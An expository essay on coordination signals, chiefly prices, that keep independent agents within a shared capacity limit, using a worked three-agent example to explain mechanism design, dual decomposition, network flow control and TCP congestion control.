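# Coordination Signals: How Independent Agents Can Be Brought to Respect System-Wide Limits

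## The problem: a shared limit that no single agent has reason to keep

A coordination signal is information that reaches independent agents while they operate and changes what is best for each of them to do, without commanding an action. An agent is any program, device, firm or person that chooses its own actions based on its own information and aims. For example, a parking charge leads drivers to stay for less time because a longer stay costs more. Economists have long studied market prices as coordination signals. Network engineers took up the idea in the 1990s to keep data traffic within the capacity of the links that carry it, and some researchers now propose it for systems made up of many AI agents. In all these settings, the agents share a limit that none of them can keep alone.

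### Three agents and a capacity of 12

Three agents draw on a resource that can supply 12 units an hour. It could be a network link, a power line or a pool of computing time. Each agent could take up to 10 units, and values an amount x at

w × ln x,

where ln is the natural logarithm and the weight w is 1 for agent 1, 2 for agent 2 and 3 for agent 3. Under this formula every extra unit is worth something, though less than the unit before it: at an amount x, a small increase is worth w/x per unit. The logarithm is a common choice in the theory of network traffic. Princeton University's *TCP Congestion Control*, a set of lecture slides, pairs it with a standard of sharing, proportional fairness, that Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998), in *Rate control in communication networks*, used to characterise the best state of a network.

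The quantity w/x is the agent's local incentive, the gain or loss to the agent from a small change in its own action. For agent 1, it is 0.5 at 2 units and 0.1 at 10. It never reaches zero, so an agent that considers nothing else takes its maximum. All three agents take 10 units, for a total of 30, which is two and a half times what the resource can supply.

This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone (Hurwicz 2007, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*). It is unusually firm because 10 is the best choice for each agent whatever the other two do. The division 2, 4, 6 would fit the capacity exactly, but it is not an equilibrium because agent 1 could gain ln 3 − ln 2, about 0.41, by going from 2 units to 3.

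The capacity of 12 is a global constraint, a limit on the agents' joint behaviour. No single agent's action determines whether it is met. If agent 1 dropped out, the other two would still take 20. The maximum of 10 is different because each agent can check it alone. With a capacity of 30, the same three agents would have no problem to solve.

*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) describes the same arithmetic on an open pasture. A herdsman who adds one animal receives nearly the whole gain, which Hardin writes as +1. The loss from overgrazing is −1, but all the herdsmen share it, so the one who caused it bears only a fraction. Economists call the rest an externality, meaning an effect of an agent's action on others that the agent does not bear.

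Bearing a fraction of the damage may not restrain agents enough to keep them within the limit. Suppose that each unit taken beyond 12 does damage worth 0.6, shared equally so that each of the three agents bears 0.2. Agent 1 now stops at 5 units, where the value of another unit, 1/x, has fallen to 0.2. Agent 2 stops at 10. Agent 3 would take 15 if it could, so it takes its maximum of 10. Total use is still 25. If the group had instead divided 12 units as 2, 4 and 6, another unit would be worth at most 0.5 to any agent, less than the 0.6 of damage it would do. With thirty agents instead of three, each would bear only 0.02 for each excess unit and would have almost no reason to hold back.

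Hardin had little faith in appeals to conscience, because a voluntary tax favours people without a conscience. He preferred charges and fines that a majority of the people affected had agreed to. His example was the parking meter, which lets drivers stay as long as they like but charges them more the longer they stay.

### What kind of limit

A constraint separates acceptable outcomes from unacceptable ones, while an objective ranks outcomes. The divisions (4, 4, 4), (2, 4, 6) and (1, 1, 10) all use exactly 12 units, so the constraint does not distinguish between them. If the objective is the sum of the three agents' values, they score 8.32, 8.84 and 6.91. The division (2, 4, 6) is the best possible, because each agent's last unit is then worth the same 0.5 and no transfer between agents would raise the total. The division (1, 1, 1) also respects the constraint but scores zero. A signal can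 therefore keep agents within the limit and still be a poor signal, if it leaves capacity idle or sends it to the wrong agents.

Writing a limit as a penalty makes it part of the objective, so the best total can exceed the limit. If each unit above the limit of 12 causes damage of 0.6, the best total is exactly 12. If the damage is 0.3, the best total is 20, because the benefit of the extra units outweighs the damage. A strict constraint would rule out any total above 12.

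Limits also differ in how they treat time:

- Some limits tolerate a brief breach. A network link with a buffer can accept data faster than it sends them on until the buffer is full, so what matters is the accumulated excess.
- Some must hold on average, like a monthly budget for computing. Only the total over the period counts.
- Some must hold at every moment. A circuit breaker trips as soon as the current is too high, however low it was an hour before.

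Suppose the three agents together take 30 units an hour for two hours out of every five and nothing in the other three. Their average is exactly 12, so they stay within an average limit. They exceed the hourly capacity by 18 units in each of the two active hours, so a buffer has to hold 36 units, which it can then clear during the three idle hours. A breaker set at 12 trips immediately. The type of limit matters for the choice of signal because many signals correct an overrun after it has begun.

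### Dispersed knowledge

Someone who knew the three weights could solve the example by dividing 12 in the proportions 1, 2 and 3. Two separate difficulties stand in the way: information is usually scattered among many actors, and those actors may use it to further their own interests (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007).

The economist Hayek discussed this scattering in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He granted that finding the best use of known resources is a problem of pure logic, whose solution requires that the rate of exchange between any two goods be the same in all their uses. (In the example, the equal 0.5 of the last units corresponds to this common rate.) But he objected that no single mind ever has all the data for the calculation. Much of the relevant knowledge concerns a particular time and place, such as a half-empty ship or an idle machine. It cannot be sent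 to a centre as statistics, because statistics lump together items whose differences matter.

As Hayek stressed, this argument is strong because conditions change. If the weights 1, 2 and 3 never changed, a planner would need to learn them only once. But if agent 2's weight jumps to 5 at noon, the best division becomes 1.33, 6.67 and 4, and only agent 2 knows of the change.

Leaving each decision to the agent on the spot solves only part of the problem, because that agent lacks knowledge of everyone else. Hayek argued that it needs very little of this knowledge. When tin becomes scarce, a higher price is enough to make its users use less, whether or not they know that a mine has closed or a new use has appeared. He claimed only that users adjust in the right direction, not perfectly, even though almost none of them know the cause of the scarcity.

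Much the same problem arises in engineering. In *Optimization Flow Control—I*, Low and Lapsley (1999) seek sending rates for many sources that maximize the sources' total value without exceeding any link's capacity. They point out that solving this centrally would require knowing every source's value function and coordinating potentially all sources, because sources that share a link constrain one another. They use "coordination signal" to mean a price that aligns each source's best choice with the best choice for the whole.

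In one setting, the least information that participants must exchange is known exactly. Hurwicz calls a process informationally decentralised when each participant starts with information about itself only, so they must exchange messages to reach a good outcome. Jordan (1982), in *The Competitive Allocation Process Is Informationally Efficient Uniquely*, studied economies in which people exchange goods they already own. He proved that, under certain regularity conditions, competitive trading is the only decentralised process that wastes no possible gain, leaves nobody worse off than at the start, and does so with the smallest possible set of messages.

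That result does not hold for every shared limit. Hurwicz reports that when agents harm one another directly, as with pollution, it may be impossible to guarantee that any finite list of numbers will be enough, even if everyone is truthful and follows the rules. The running example is a mild case because its agents affect one another only through a single total.

### Agents with their own aims

The other difficulty is that agents can gain by misreporting their weights, even if communication used no resources. Suppose a planner asks each agent for its weight and divides the 12 units in proportion to the answers. Agent 1 receives 2 units if it answers truthfully, but 12 × 3/8, or 4.5, if it answers 3 while the others are honest. The others can reason the same way. If 3 is the highest answer the planner accepts, all three give it and receive 4 units each. The total stays at 12, so the constraint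 holds, but the planner has learned nothing about the true weights, and the sum of values drops from 8.84 to 8.32.

Hurwicz brought this problem into economic theory in 1972, which Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, regards as the step beyond Hayek. Hurwicz introduced the concept of incentive compatibility, which Ledyard (1989), in *Incentive Compatibility*, defines as the property of a process whose participants would not find it advantageous to break its rules. Myerson splits the requirement in two. Agents need a reason to report honestly what only they know, and a reason to follow the plan when others cannot watch them. Agent 1 fails on honesty if it exaggerates its weight, and on obedience if it receives a share of 2 and takes 10.

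A plan that gives people a reason to be honest may have to give up some of the possible gains from trade. Myerson considers the sale of a single object, worth either 0 or 80 dollars to the seller and either 20 or 100 to the buyer, with each value equally likely and known only to its holder. If a mediator recommends a price halfway between the two reported values, a seller whose true value is 0 gains an average of 30 dollars by reporting honestly and 45 by claiming 80. Even the plan that produces the most trade while treating both sides alike and keeping them honest leaves a one in twelve chance that no sale takes place although both sides would gain. In Myerson's account, economists now had to consider incentive constraints as well as limited resources, which they had always considered.

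The two difficulties can also conflict. Ledyard's *Incentive compatibility and incomplete information* summarises Hurwicz's result that in some exchange economies, every decentralised process that reaches efficient outcomes and lets participants decline to trade gives someone a reason to distort information. Jordan's competitive process falls under this result because it reaches efficient outcomes and leaves nobody worse off than without trade. A process can therefore need as little communication as possible and still reward a participant who manipulates the messages.

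An equilibrium that respects the limit still has to be enforced. Hurwicz denies that equilibria enforce themselves, because the definition compares only the moves that the rules allow. Under a quota of 2 units, agent 1 cannot gain by any permitted move, but it can gain a good deal by breaking the quota and taking 10. Something has to meter use and impose consequences for violations. This need not be a person. One of Hurwicz's examples is a device in a car park that slashes the tyres of anyone leaving by an unauthorised exit.

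Giving every agent the same goal would remove the conflict of interest, which is why, as Groves notes, the theory of teams has no incentive problem. But the knowledge would still be scattered. *Mechanism-Based Intelligence* (Grassi, 2026) names a "Hayekian" information problem and a "Hurwiczian" incentive problem as the two obstacles for systems of many AI agents, and proposes prices as the answer to both.

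### What "without a central controller" can mean

A central controller is a body that sees the whole system and assigns actions. Systems can depart from that model by degrees:

- A planner assigns actions. In the example it would gather the weights and order 2, 4 and 6. Myerson's mediator is a milder relative, which collects confidential reports and recommends an action to each agent but cannot compel any of them.
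- A signal-setter posts one number. It needs to observe only that use stands at 30 against a capacity of 12. It does not have to learn a single weight, and the agents decide for themselves how to respond.
- Each resource signals for itself. In Low and Lapsley's scheme every link works out its own price from the traffic passing through it, and a source receives the sum of the prices along its path. Nobody observes the network as a whole.
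- Agents signal only to their neighbours. No meter reads the total, and information about it has to spread from one agent to the next.

Setting a posted price can require more knowledge than the simple case suggests. The planner in *Mechanism-Based Intelligence* leaves the agents' costs private, but it must know how all their actions combine to produce the system's result, which is far more than one total. Grassi also concedes that the design offers no informational advantage when all costs are public and a centre can assign the actions. The case for decentralisation is strongest when some costs are private or no centre can assign the actions.

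Even the most decentralised arrangement usually has a designer, someone who chose the figure 12, installed the meter or wrote the rule by which a link revises its price. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Infrastructure*, a curriculum on cooperation among AI systems, describes this as a limitation of designing incentives from above, because the designer needs enough control over the agents' surroundings to set the rules, and whoever has that control may not want to promote cooperation. Social norms are a partial exception, since they can arise without a legislator and depend on sanctions by other members of the group. "Without a central controller" therefore means that, while the system runs, no single body both sees the whole and assigns the actions.

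### Five kinds of signal

Hardin's options for an overcrowded national park included auctioning the right to enter, which sets a price, and allotting it by lottery, which hands out quotas by chance. The remaining three kinds of signal are less familiar: a payment tied to an agent's effect on everyone else, a random draw that all agents can see, and a trace in the environment. Traces are the basis of what biologists call stigmergy, in which agents leave marks in shared surroundings and later respond to them. Grassi (2026), in *Feedback-Coupled Memory Systems*, models a related kind of coordination, in which the environment stores the effects of past activity and each agent receives only a local push from it.

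| Signal | What reaches the agent | Who computes it | What it changes for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | A charge per unit of use | A signal-setter, or each resource from its own load | The cost of taking one more unit |
| Quota | A maximum amount, its share of the limit | A signal-setter that divides the limit and revises the shares | The range of actions open to it |
| Payment for marginal effect | A sum that depends on how its action alters the outcome for others | A body that can work out that effect | Its own gain, which now includes gains and losses to others |
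| Public random signal | The result of a draw, or a suggestion based on one | A random device that all agents trust | What it can expect the others to do |
| Environmental trace | A mark or condition that earlier activity left behind | Nobody; it builds up from the agents' own actions | The local conditions to which it responds next |

The price in the first row can be a bare number that a link sends to a source, rather than money. A program written to subtract that number from the value of sending will slow down as a paying customer would, but other programs can ignore it unless something enforces the charge.

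## Prices that stand for a shared limit

A single price can bring the three agents' total down from 30 units to exactly 12. If a signal-setter charges 0.5 per unit, agent 1 takes 2 units, agent 2 takes 4 and agent 3 takes 6, which is the best possible division of the capacity.

### One problem becomes three

The group's problem is to choose the amounts x₁, x₂ and x₃ that

maximise ln x₁ + 2 ln x₂ + 3 ln x₃, subject to x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 12.

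The total value is already a sum with one term for each agent. Only the capacity ties the agents together, because the room left for agent 1 depends on what the other two take. Lagrange's method unties them by putting a charge in place of the limit. It subtracts a price p, which may be zero but not negative, for every unit of use above 12, and adds the same amount for every unit below:

L = ln x₁ + 2 ln x₂ + 3 ln x₃ − p × (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 12)

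This expression is the Lagrangian. Sorting its terms by agent gives

L = (ln x₁ − p x₁) + (2 ln x₂ − p x₂) + (3 ln x₃ − p x₃) + 12p

Each bracket contains only one agent's amount, and the last term contains no amounts. For any fixed price, L is therefore largest when each agent maximises its own bracket, which is its value minus the price times its use. To do this, an agent needs only the price and its own weight. Splitting a constrained problem in this way into one problem per agent, linked only by prices, is called dual decomposition. In the lecture slides *Alternative Decompositions for Distributed Maximization of Network Utility*, Palomar (2020) calls the agents' problems "subproblems" and the search for the right price the "master problem".

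An agent with weight w gains from taking a little more as long as w/x is greater than p, so it stops at x = w/p. The three agents together take 6/p, which equals 12 when p is 0.5. This calculation assumes price-taking, which means that each agent ignores its own influence on the price. A later section drops that assumption.

At this price, each agent maximises its own value after payment, while the group's problem is to maximise total value before payment. The division (2, 4, 6) does both. Each agent already has the amount that leaves it the most after payment, so no other division can leave the agents with more in total. They pay 6 for (2, 4, 6) and would pay no more than that for any other division that fits within 12 units. Since total value is the payment plus what is left, no other division that fits can be worth more. For example, (4, 4, 4) has a value of 8.32, which leaves 2.32 after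 a payment of 6, while (2, 4, 6) has a value of 8.84, which leaves 2.84.

The last step works only if the agents use the whole capacity or the price is zero. At a price of 1, they take 1, 2 and 3 units. Each does as well as it can at that price, but half the capacity is unused and the total value is only 4.68. With a capacity of 30, the right price would be zero, because the agents could all take their maximum of 10.

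The right price also measures how scarce the capacity is. With a capacity of C, the best achievable total is a constant plus 6 ln C, so it rises with capacity at a rate of 6/C per unit, or 0.5 when C is 12. Economists call this rate the shadow price of the limit. A whole extra unit adds slightly less, 0.48, because the value of extra capacity falls as capacity grows. In *Nonlinear Programming*, Kuhn and Tucker gave Lagrange's multipliers this kind of economic meaning, interpreting them as prices for the unused balances of basic commodities.

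### Conditions for the right price to exist

The shape of the value curves affects whether a right price exists, although the proof that 0.5 is the right price did not use their shape.

The usual requirement is that values be concave, meaning that each further unit is worth no more than the one before. Suppose instead that an agent can take up to 10 units and values x units at x²/10. It takes all 10 at any price below 1 per unit and none at any price above 1. No price leads it to take 5, so if the best division gives it 5, prices cannot produce that division.

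If an agent's value function is strictly concave, meaning each unit is worth less to it than the one before, the agent has only one best response to each price. But an agent that values every unit at exactly 5 is indifferent between all amounts when the price is 5. In *Iterative Methods for Concave Programming* (1958), Uzawa handled such linear values by subtracting a small quadratic term from the objective. He proved that if the term is small enough, the solution of the altered problem also solves the original.

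Actions must also be divisible. If agents can adjust their use by any small amount and their values are strictly concave, total use changes smoothly with the price, so it cannot skip 12.

The remaining condition, called Slater's condition, is that a feasible interior point exists, meaning some division leaves part of the capacity unused. *Asynchronous multi-class traffic management in wide area networks* (2023) uses it, together with convexity, for a similar price scheme. Uzawa showed that this condition keeps the price finite. For example, the division (1, 2, 3) is worth 4.68 and leaves 6 units unused. At the right price, L for this division is 4.68 + 6p, which cannot exceed the best total of 8.84, so the price is at most 4.16/6, or 0.69. If the capacity were 0, no division would leave anything unused and this bound would not exist. An agent that valued its use at √x would then take a little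 at every finite price, because the value per unit grows without limit as x approaches 0.

### Finding the price by trial

The signal-setter can start with any price, watch the total and correct the price after each round:

new price = old price + step × (total use − 12)

If the result is negative, the price becomes zero. The step is a small fixed number. The example below starts from a price of 1 and uses a step of 0.05.

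| Round | Price | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Total use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 0.700 | 1.43 | 2.86 | 4.29 | 8.57 |
| 3 | 0.529 | 1.89 | 3.78 | 5.68 | 11.35 |
| 4 | 0.496 | 2.02 | 4.03 | 6.05 | 12.09 |
| 5 | 0.501 | 2.00 | 3.99 | 5.99 | 11.98 |

In round 4 the agents exceed the capacity by 0.09 units. A link with a buffer would absorb this, but a circuit breaker set at exactly 12 would trip. Boyd notes in *Decomposition Applications*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, that with this method the amounts often exceed the limits along the way and are sure to respect them only in the long run. His remedy is to divide each flow by the largest ratio of load to capacity on its route. In the example this gives 2, 4 and 6 in every round, because the agents' amounts are in the proportions 1, 2 and 3 at any price. This is a lucky result that other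 value curves would not produce.

The rule follows from the Lagrangian L. Let D(p) be the value of L once every agent has made its best choice at price p. For any division within the limit, L is at least as large as the total value because it adds a credit for unused capacity. D(p) is therefore an upper bound on the best achievable total at every price. This bound is 10.68 at a price of 1 and reaches its minimum of 8.84 at a price of 0.5, where it equals the best total. The slope of D is 12 − 6/p, which is capacity minus total use. The rule moves the price against this slope, which lowers the bound if the step is small enough.

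Economists devised this process decades before network engineers used it. In the nineteenth century, Walras described markets as groping towards equilibrium, with prices rising where demand exceeded supply and falling where supply exceeded demand. Arrow and Hurwicz turned this kind of process into a method of calculation in *A Gradient Method for Approximating Saddle Points and Constrained Maxima* (1951). Their *Gradient Methods for Constrained Maxima* (1957) related a constrained maximum to a two-player game. In the running example, one player would choose amounts to raise L, and the other would choose a price to lower it.

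Uzawa's chapter in Arrow, Hurwicz and Uzawa's *Studies in linear and non-linear programming* (1958) starts with a method in which amounts and prices both change gradually. It then modifies the method so that the amounts jump to their best values at the current prices, which gives the rule in the table. Uzawa proved that this version converges for linear limits, such as a cap on a sum, if the step is small enough. *Market Mechanisms and Mathematical Programming* (Uzawa, 1960) credits Samuelson with the first study of the competitive method, in linear problems.

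### How large a step

Near the right price, the effect of a step is easy to work out. Total use is 6/p, so a small rise in the price reduces it at a rate of 6/p², which is 24 when p is 0.5. If the price is too high by a small amount e, total use falls short of 12 by about 24e, and the rule lowers the price by step × 24e. The error that remains is

(1 − 24 × step) × e

The error shrinks if the factor in front of it lies between −1 and 1, which requires a step below 1/12. With a step of 0.05, the factor is −0.2, so each error is about a fifth as large as the last and on the opposite side, which explains the breach in round 4. With a step of 1/24 or less, the factor is not negative, so a price that starts above 0.5 comes down to it without a breach. However, a very small step takes many rounds.

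With a step of 0.1 the factor is −1.4, so errors near the right price grow. If the price again starts at 1, total use runs 6, 15, 8.57, 16.8, 7.17, and then settles into alternating between about 16.9 and 7.1. These two totals average exactly 12, so the agents would satisfy a limit that only has to hold on average. Even then they would be worse off, because their values average 8.29 a round instead of 8.84.

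The figure of 24 depends on the agents' weights, which the signal-setter does not know. Low and Lapsley discuss Newton's method, which divides each correction by the agents' combined sensitivity to price and usually converges much faster. But they rejected the exact version as impractical because a link would need information about how sharply the value curves of distant sources bend. *Accelerated Gradient Methods for Networked Optimization* (2012) speeds up the link's rule by carrying over part of earlier price changes, so each correction depends on how fast the error is changing as well as on its size.

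The step can also shrink over time. Palomar notes that shrinking steps are sure to reach the best value under mild conditions, while a constant step has to be small enough but is more convenient for distributed systems. Shrinking steps have a serious weakness when conditions change. If agent 2's weight jumps to 5 at noon, after the step has become tiny, the price will take a very long time to adjust.

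### Many links at once

A network has many limits, and each source may use several links. Low and Lapsley apply the same rule to every link separately. In each round of their basic algorithm:

- A link adds up the rates of the sources that use it and changes its price by the step times the excess over its capacity, never going below zero. It sends the new price to those sources.
- A source receives the sum of the prices on its path and chooses the rate that maximises its value minus the cost. It reports the new rate to the links it uses.

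Adding up the link prices along a source's path charges it for all the scarce capacity it occupies. Suppose two links each have a capacity of 12. Source A crosses both, source B uses only the first and source C only the second, and each values a rate x at ln x. The right price is 1/8 on each link. Source A faces a total price of 1/4 and takes 4 units, while B and C each face 1/8 and take 8. Low and Lapsley prove more generally that when two sources have identical values and one's path includes all of the other's links and more, the source with the longer path gets no higher a rate. They regard this as natural when the aim is the highest total value, because a unit sent over a long path uses more resources. If the result is unwelcome, they suggest giving long connections larger weights.

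Their first theorem states that the algorithm approaches the best rates from any starting point if the values are strictly concave, with a bend that never becomes too slight, and if

step < 2 / (α × L × S)

Here α is the greatest sensitivity of any source's rate to its price, L is the number of links on the longest path and S is the number of sources on the most crowded link. In the running example, L is 1 and S is 3. Agent 1's sensitivity is 100 when it takes 10 units, so the theorem guarantees convergence for steps below 1/150. This limit is more than twelve times stricter than 1/12 because the theorem covers the worst starting point, while the bound of 1/12 applies only near the right price. Near that price, the error shrinks by 16 percent a round at a step of 1/150, compared with 80 percent at 0.05.

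The theorem determines the rates but not always the prices. If two links carry exactly the same sources, only the sum of their prices affects those sources, and many pairs of prices have the same sum.

In a large network, messages take time to arrive and there is no common clock. Low and Lapsley therefore also give an asynchronous version, in which links and sources update at different times. Each link or source uses the latest figures it has received or an average of recent ones. By their second theorem, a sufficiently small step still leads to the best rates, provided that the delays and the gaps between updates are bounded.

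How small the step must be depends on the delay. If the signal-setter in the running example always works from usage figures that are one round old, the largest step that lets the price settle near the right level drops from 1/12 to 1/24. A step of 0.05, which worked well with fresh information, now produces lasting oscillations.

The published proof of the second theorem had a gap at exactly this point. It relied on the claim that the expression

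y₁² + … + yₙ² + z² − (y₁ + … + yₙ) × z

is never negative, where the y terms represent the sizes of past price changes and z the latest one. Karbowski (2002), in *Correction to Low and Lapsley's article "Optimization Flow Control, I"*, gave a counterexample with five past changes: if they are 5, 4, 3, 4 and 5 and z is 10, the expression equals −19. The claim holds for up to four past changes and can fail for more, so the longer the delays, the less the proof covered.

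Karbowski repaired the proof using the elementary inequality yz ≤ (y² + z²)/2. In the repaired version, the algorithm converges if 1/step exceeds A₁ + 2A₂t₀, where t₀ is the bound on the delay and A₁ and A₂ are constants of the network. The theorem still holds, but the largest step it allows shrinks as delays grow.

In a companion note of the same year, *Errors in Low and Lapsley's article "Optimization Flow Control, I"*, Karbowski also showed that the proof of the first theorem misused the mean value theorem, which does not hold for functions with several outputs. Edward Fan of UCLA had found this mistake independently, and a standard textbook result fixed it. Low then posted a corrected version of the article.

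Both theorems assume fixed capacities and a fixed set of sources. To test changing conditions, Low and Lapsley built a prototype on two personal computers, with three sources that started 40 seconds apart and prices that changed every half second. The measured rates and prices stayed close to the calculated optimum as sources came and went. While all three sources were active in the first test, one link had spare capacity and its price was zero. When the researchers doubled one source's weight, it received twice the bandwidth of each of the others. The test was small and its conditions changed slowly, so it supports the claim that the method can follow gradual change but provides little evidence about sudden swings in a large network. The scheme also needs explicit messages about rates and prices, which the internet of the time did not carry.

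### Paying first and receiving a share

Kelly and colleagues had solved the same problem differently a year earlier. In Low and Lapsley's scheme, a source chooses its rate and pays what the network charges. In Kelly's, a source chooses how much to pay and receives whatever rate the network allocates. The two are easy to compare when values are logarithmic, because an agent that takes w/p units at a price of p always spends w. The agents in the running example pay 1, 2 and 3, and sharing 12 units in proportion to those payments gives 2, 4 and 6 again. *Global Optimization with End-to-End Congestion*, an annotated reading list from ICIR, summarises Kelly's earlier work as showing that this way of sharing maximises total value for concave values in general, once users choose what to pay.

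Kelly and colleagues proved that their algorithms settle at a proportionally fair allocation. Lecture slides from Princeton University define an allocation as proportionally fair if no move to another feasible allocation makes the weighted sum of percentage changes positive. Moving from (4, 4, 4) to (2, 4, 6) halves agent 1's amount and raises agent 3's by half. The weighted sum is −0.5 + 3 × 0.5, or +1, so (4, 4, 4) is not proportionally fair. At (2, 4, 6), each agent's weight divided by its amount is 0.5, so the weighted sum for any move is 0.5 times the change in total use. The sum cannot be positive because the total is already at its limit of 12.

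"Fair" here means fair relative to the weights. Low and Lapsley show that almost any allocation that fills the links is the best one for some choice of value functions, so a designer who sets the weights decides how capacity is divided. If the weights represent what people are willing to pay, richer users will receive more.

To prove stability, Kelly and colleagues used a Lyapunov function, a quantity that moves in one direction whenever the system is not at rest, and so rules out endless cycling. In one of their two types of algorithm, each source changes its rate continuously at a speed proportional to

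w − x × q

where q is the charge per unit and rises with the load. The source speeds up while its bill is below the amount it has chosen to pay, and slows down when the bill is higher. Now consider the total value of all rates minus a cost that accumulates as load grows. A small increase in one source's rate changes this quantity by w/x − q per unit, which has the same sign as w − x × q. Every source is thus always moving in the direction that raises the common quantity, although it responds only to its own bill. The quantity climbs until each bill equals the chosen payment.

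This version solves an approximation of the original problem, because the charge is a fixed function of the load and does not keep rising while an excess lasts. How well the total load stays within capacity depends on how steeply the charge rises near that limit. The other type adjusts the prices, as Low and Lapsley do.

In the running example, D(p) serves as the Lyapunov function. With a step of 0.05, it falls from 10.68 to 9.22, 8.85 and 8.84, even in the round when total use overshoots the limit. With a step of 0.1, it falls from 10.68 to 8.98 but then rises to 9.22, so it no longer guarantees convergence. Low and Lapsley likewise note that D is a Lyapunov function for their scheme only if the step is small enough.

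### When no price separates the agents

Suppose the resource can serve one agent at a time, and two agents each value the whole unit at 5 and a part of it at nothing. The best outcome is for exactly one of them to have it. Both try to take it at any price below 5, and neither does at any price above 5. At exactly 5, each is indifferent, so the price alone can't determine which of them should take it.

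The update rule does not help. If the price starts at 5.05 and the step is 0.1, neither agent takes the unit, so the price falls to 4.95. Both agents then take it, and the price returns to 5.05. Use alternates between 0 and 2 forever. A smaller step makes the price swings smaller but does not stop the alternation.

A price can separate the agents if they value the unit even slightly differently. If one valued it at 5 and the other at 4, only the first would buy at any price in between. Identical agents need something besides the price, such as a public coin toss, which a later section describes.

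Indivisible units can also cause a duality gap, the difference between the best achievable total and the lowest upper bound D(p) that any price can give. With a capacity of 1 there is no gap, because at a price of 5, D is 5, which is also the best total. The price passes the derivation's test, since each agent is making a best choice when one takes the unit and the other does not. Its only shortcoming is that it does not ensure the agents choose that division.

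Raising the capacity to 1.5 creates a gap between the best total and the lowest bound. Still only one agent can have a whole unit, so the best total is still 5. At a price of 5, neither agent gains anything after payment, so D is the price times the capacity, or 7.5. D is higher at other prices, such as 8 at a price of 4 and 9 at a price of 6, so 7.5 is the lowest bound. The agents could achieve that total if they could use fractions of a unit at proportional value. The gap of 2.5 is the value, at a price of 5, of the spare half unit that neither agent can use.

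A gap can keep the update rule from settling on a workable price even when one exists. If the capacity is still 1.5 and the agents value a whole unit at 4 and 5, then at a price of 4.5 only the second agent takes a unit, which is the best outcome. But half a unit of capacity is unused, so the rule lowers the price until it drops below 4 and both agents take one. The price then hovers around 4, and the agents exceed the capacity about half the time.

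The gap matters less when there are more agents. With 200 agents who each value a whole unit at 5, and a capacity of 100.5, the best total is 500 and the lowest bound is 502.5. The gap is still 2.5, but that is only half a percent of the total. But the agents would still all switch at the same price, so total use would swing between 0 and 200. Varied values would prevent this. If the values were spread evenly between 4 and 6, a price change of 0.01 would move only one agent.

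The value curve of network traffic can also be non-concave without being strictly all-or-nothing. A video call, for example, is almost worthless below a certain rate and gains little above it. *The Successive Approximation Approach for NUM Frameworks with Elastic and Inelastic Traffic* (2011) replaces such curves with concave approximations, finds the right prices for these, then revises the approximations and repeats. Between repetitions, every source has to tell all the others how much value it obtained, so the sources give up some of the privacy that prices allow. The method converges to a division that meets the standard conditions for an optimum, but when values are not concave, a division that is not the best can also meet them.

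## Who computes the signal when nobody is in charge

In Low and Lapsley's scheme, each link sets its own price from the traffic it carries, so nobody has to see the whole network. But the best step size depends on how sharply the agents react to a price, which still seemed to require outside knowledge. In *Optimization Flow Control with Newton-like Algorithm*, Athuraliya and Low have each link estimate that reaction from its own records. The link divides the latest change in traffic by the latest change in price and uses the result to scale its next price correction. In the running example, lowering the price from 1 to 0.7 raises total use from 6 to 8.57, so the estimated sensitivity is 8.57. Use is still 3.43 below the limit of 12, so the link lowers the price by 3.43/8.57, or 0.4. Total use jumps to 20, then moves to 10.34, 11.28, 12.12 and 11.99. Nobody had to supply the true sensitivity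 of 24, but the first estimate pushed use far over the limit. In the researchers' simulation of five connections, the rates also settled much faster than with a fixed step, but swung more widely before settling. With several links the estimate is rougher, because a link has no record of price changes elsewhere on its senders' paths.

### Queues, losses and marks as prices

The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) governs much of the internet's traffic without a posted price. A sender splits its data into packets, and the recipient acknowledges each one. The sender's window is the maximum number of packets it may have awaiting acknowledgement at once. The sender's rate is roughly the window divided by the round-trip time, the time between sending a packet and receiving its acknowledgement. When packets arrive at a link faster than it can forward them, they wait in a buffer. If the buffer is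 full, the link drops any new packets that arrive.

A queue carries out the price rule automatically. If the three agents use 15 units in an hour, the queue grows by 3 units and the wait grows by 3/12 of an hour. In general,

new wait = old wait + (total use − 12)/12,

with a minimum of zero. This is the earlier price rule with a step of 1/12. Chiang, Low and colleagues, in *Layering as Optimization Decomposition*, derive the same equation for TCP Vegas, a version of TCP whose senders react to waiting time. Senders using TCP Reno, an older and more common version at the time, react to the fraction of packets lost. Waiting times add up along a path, and so do loss rates as long as they are small, so either measure charges a sender for every crowded link it uses.

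The drawback of using the wait as the price is a permanent queue. At a price of 0.5, the wait is half an hour and the queue is 6 units. If more agents join, the right price rises and the queue must grow with it. With explicit congestion notification (ECN), a link instead sends the signal by setting a bit in the packet's header, and the recipient reports the mark to the sender. *Estimation of Congestion Price Using Probabilistic Packet Marking* treats this separation of the signal from packet loss as a condition for running networks with little loss and delay.

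### Two senders and one bit

In *Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance*, Chiu and Jain (1989) asked what senders can achieve if the only feedback they receive is whether the resource is overloaded. They recommended additive increase and multiplicative decrease. While the resource has room, every sender adds a fixed amount to its rate, and when it is overloaded, every sender cuts its rate by the same proportion.

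Suppose two senders share the capacity of 12, starting at rates of 2 and 8. Each adds 1 per round until their total exceeds 12, then halves its rate. The fairness index in the table is (x₁ + x₂)² / (2(x₁² + x₂²)), which equals 1 when the rates x₁ and x₂ are equal.

| Overload | Rates at overload | Rates after halving | Gap after halving | Fairness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 2, 8 | 6 | 0.74 |
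| 1 | 4, 10 | 2, 5 | 3 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 5, 8 | 2.5, 4 | 1.5 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 5.5, 7 | 2.75, 3.5 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 5.75, 6.5 | 2.875, 3.25 | 0.375 | 1.00 |

Adding 1 to both rates leaves the gap between them unchanged, and halving both rates halves it. The senders therefore approach equal shares without information about each other's rates, the capacity or even the number of senders. If they subtracted a fixed amount at each overload instead of halving their rates, the gap of 6 would never close. If they used multiplication to increase their rates as well as to reduce them, one rate would always be four times the other.

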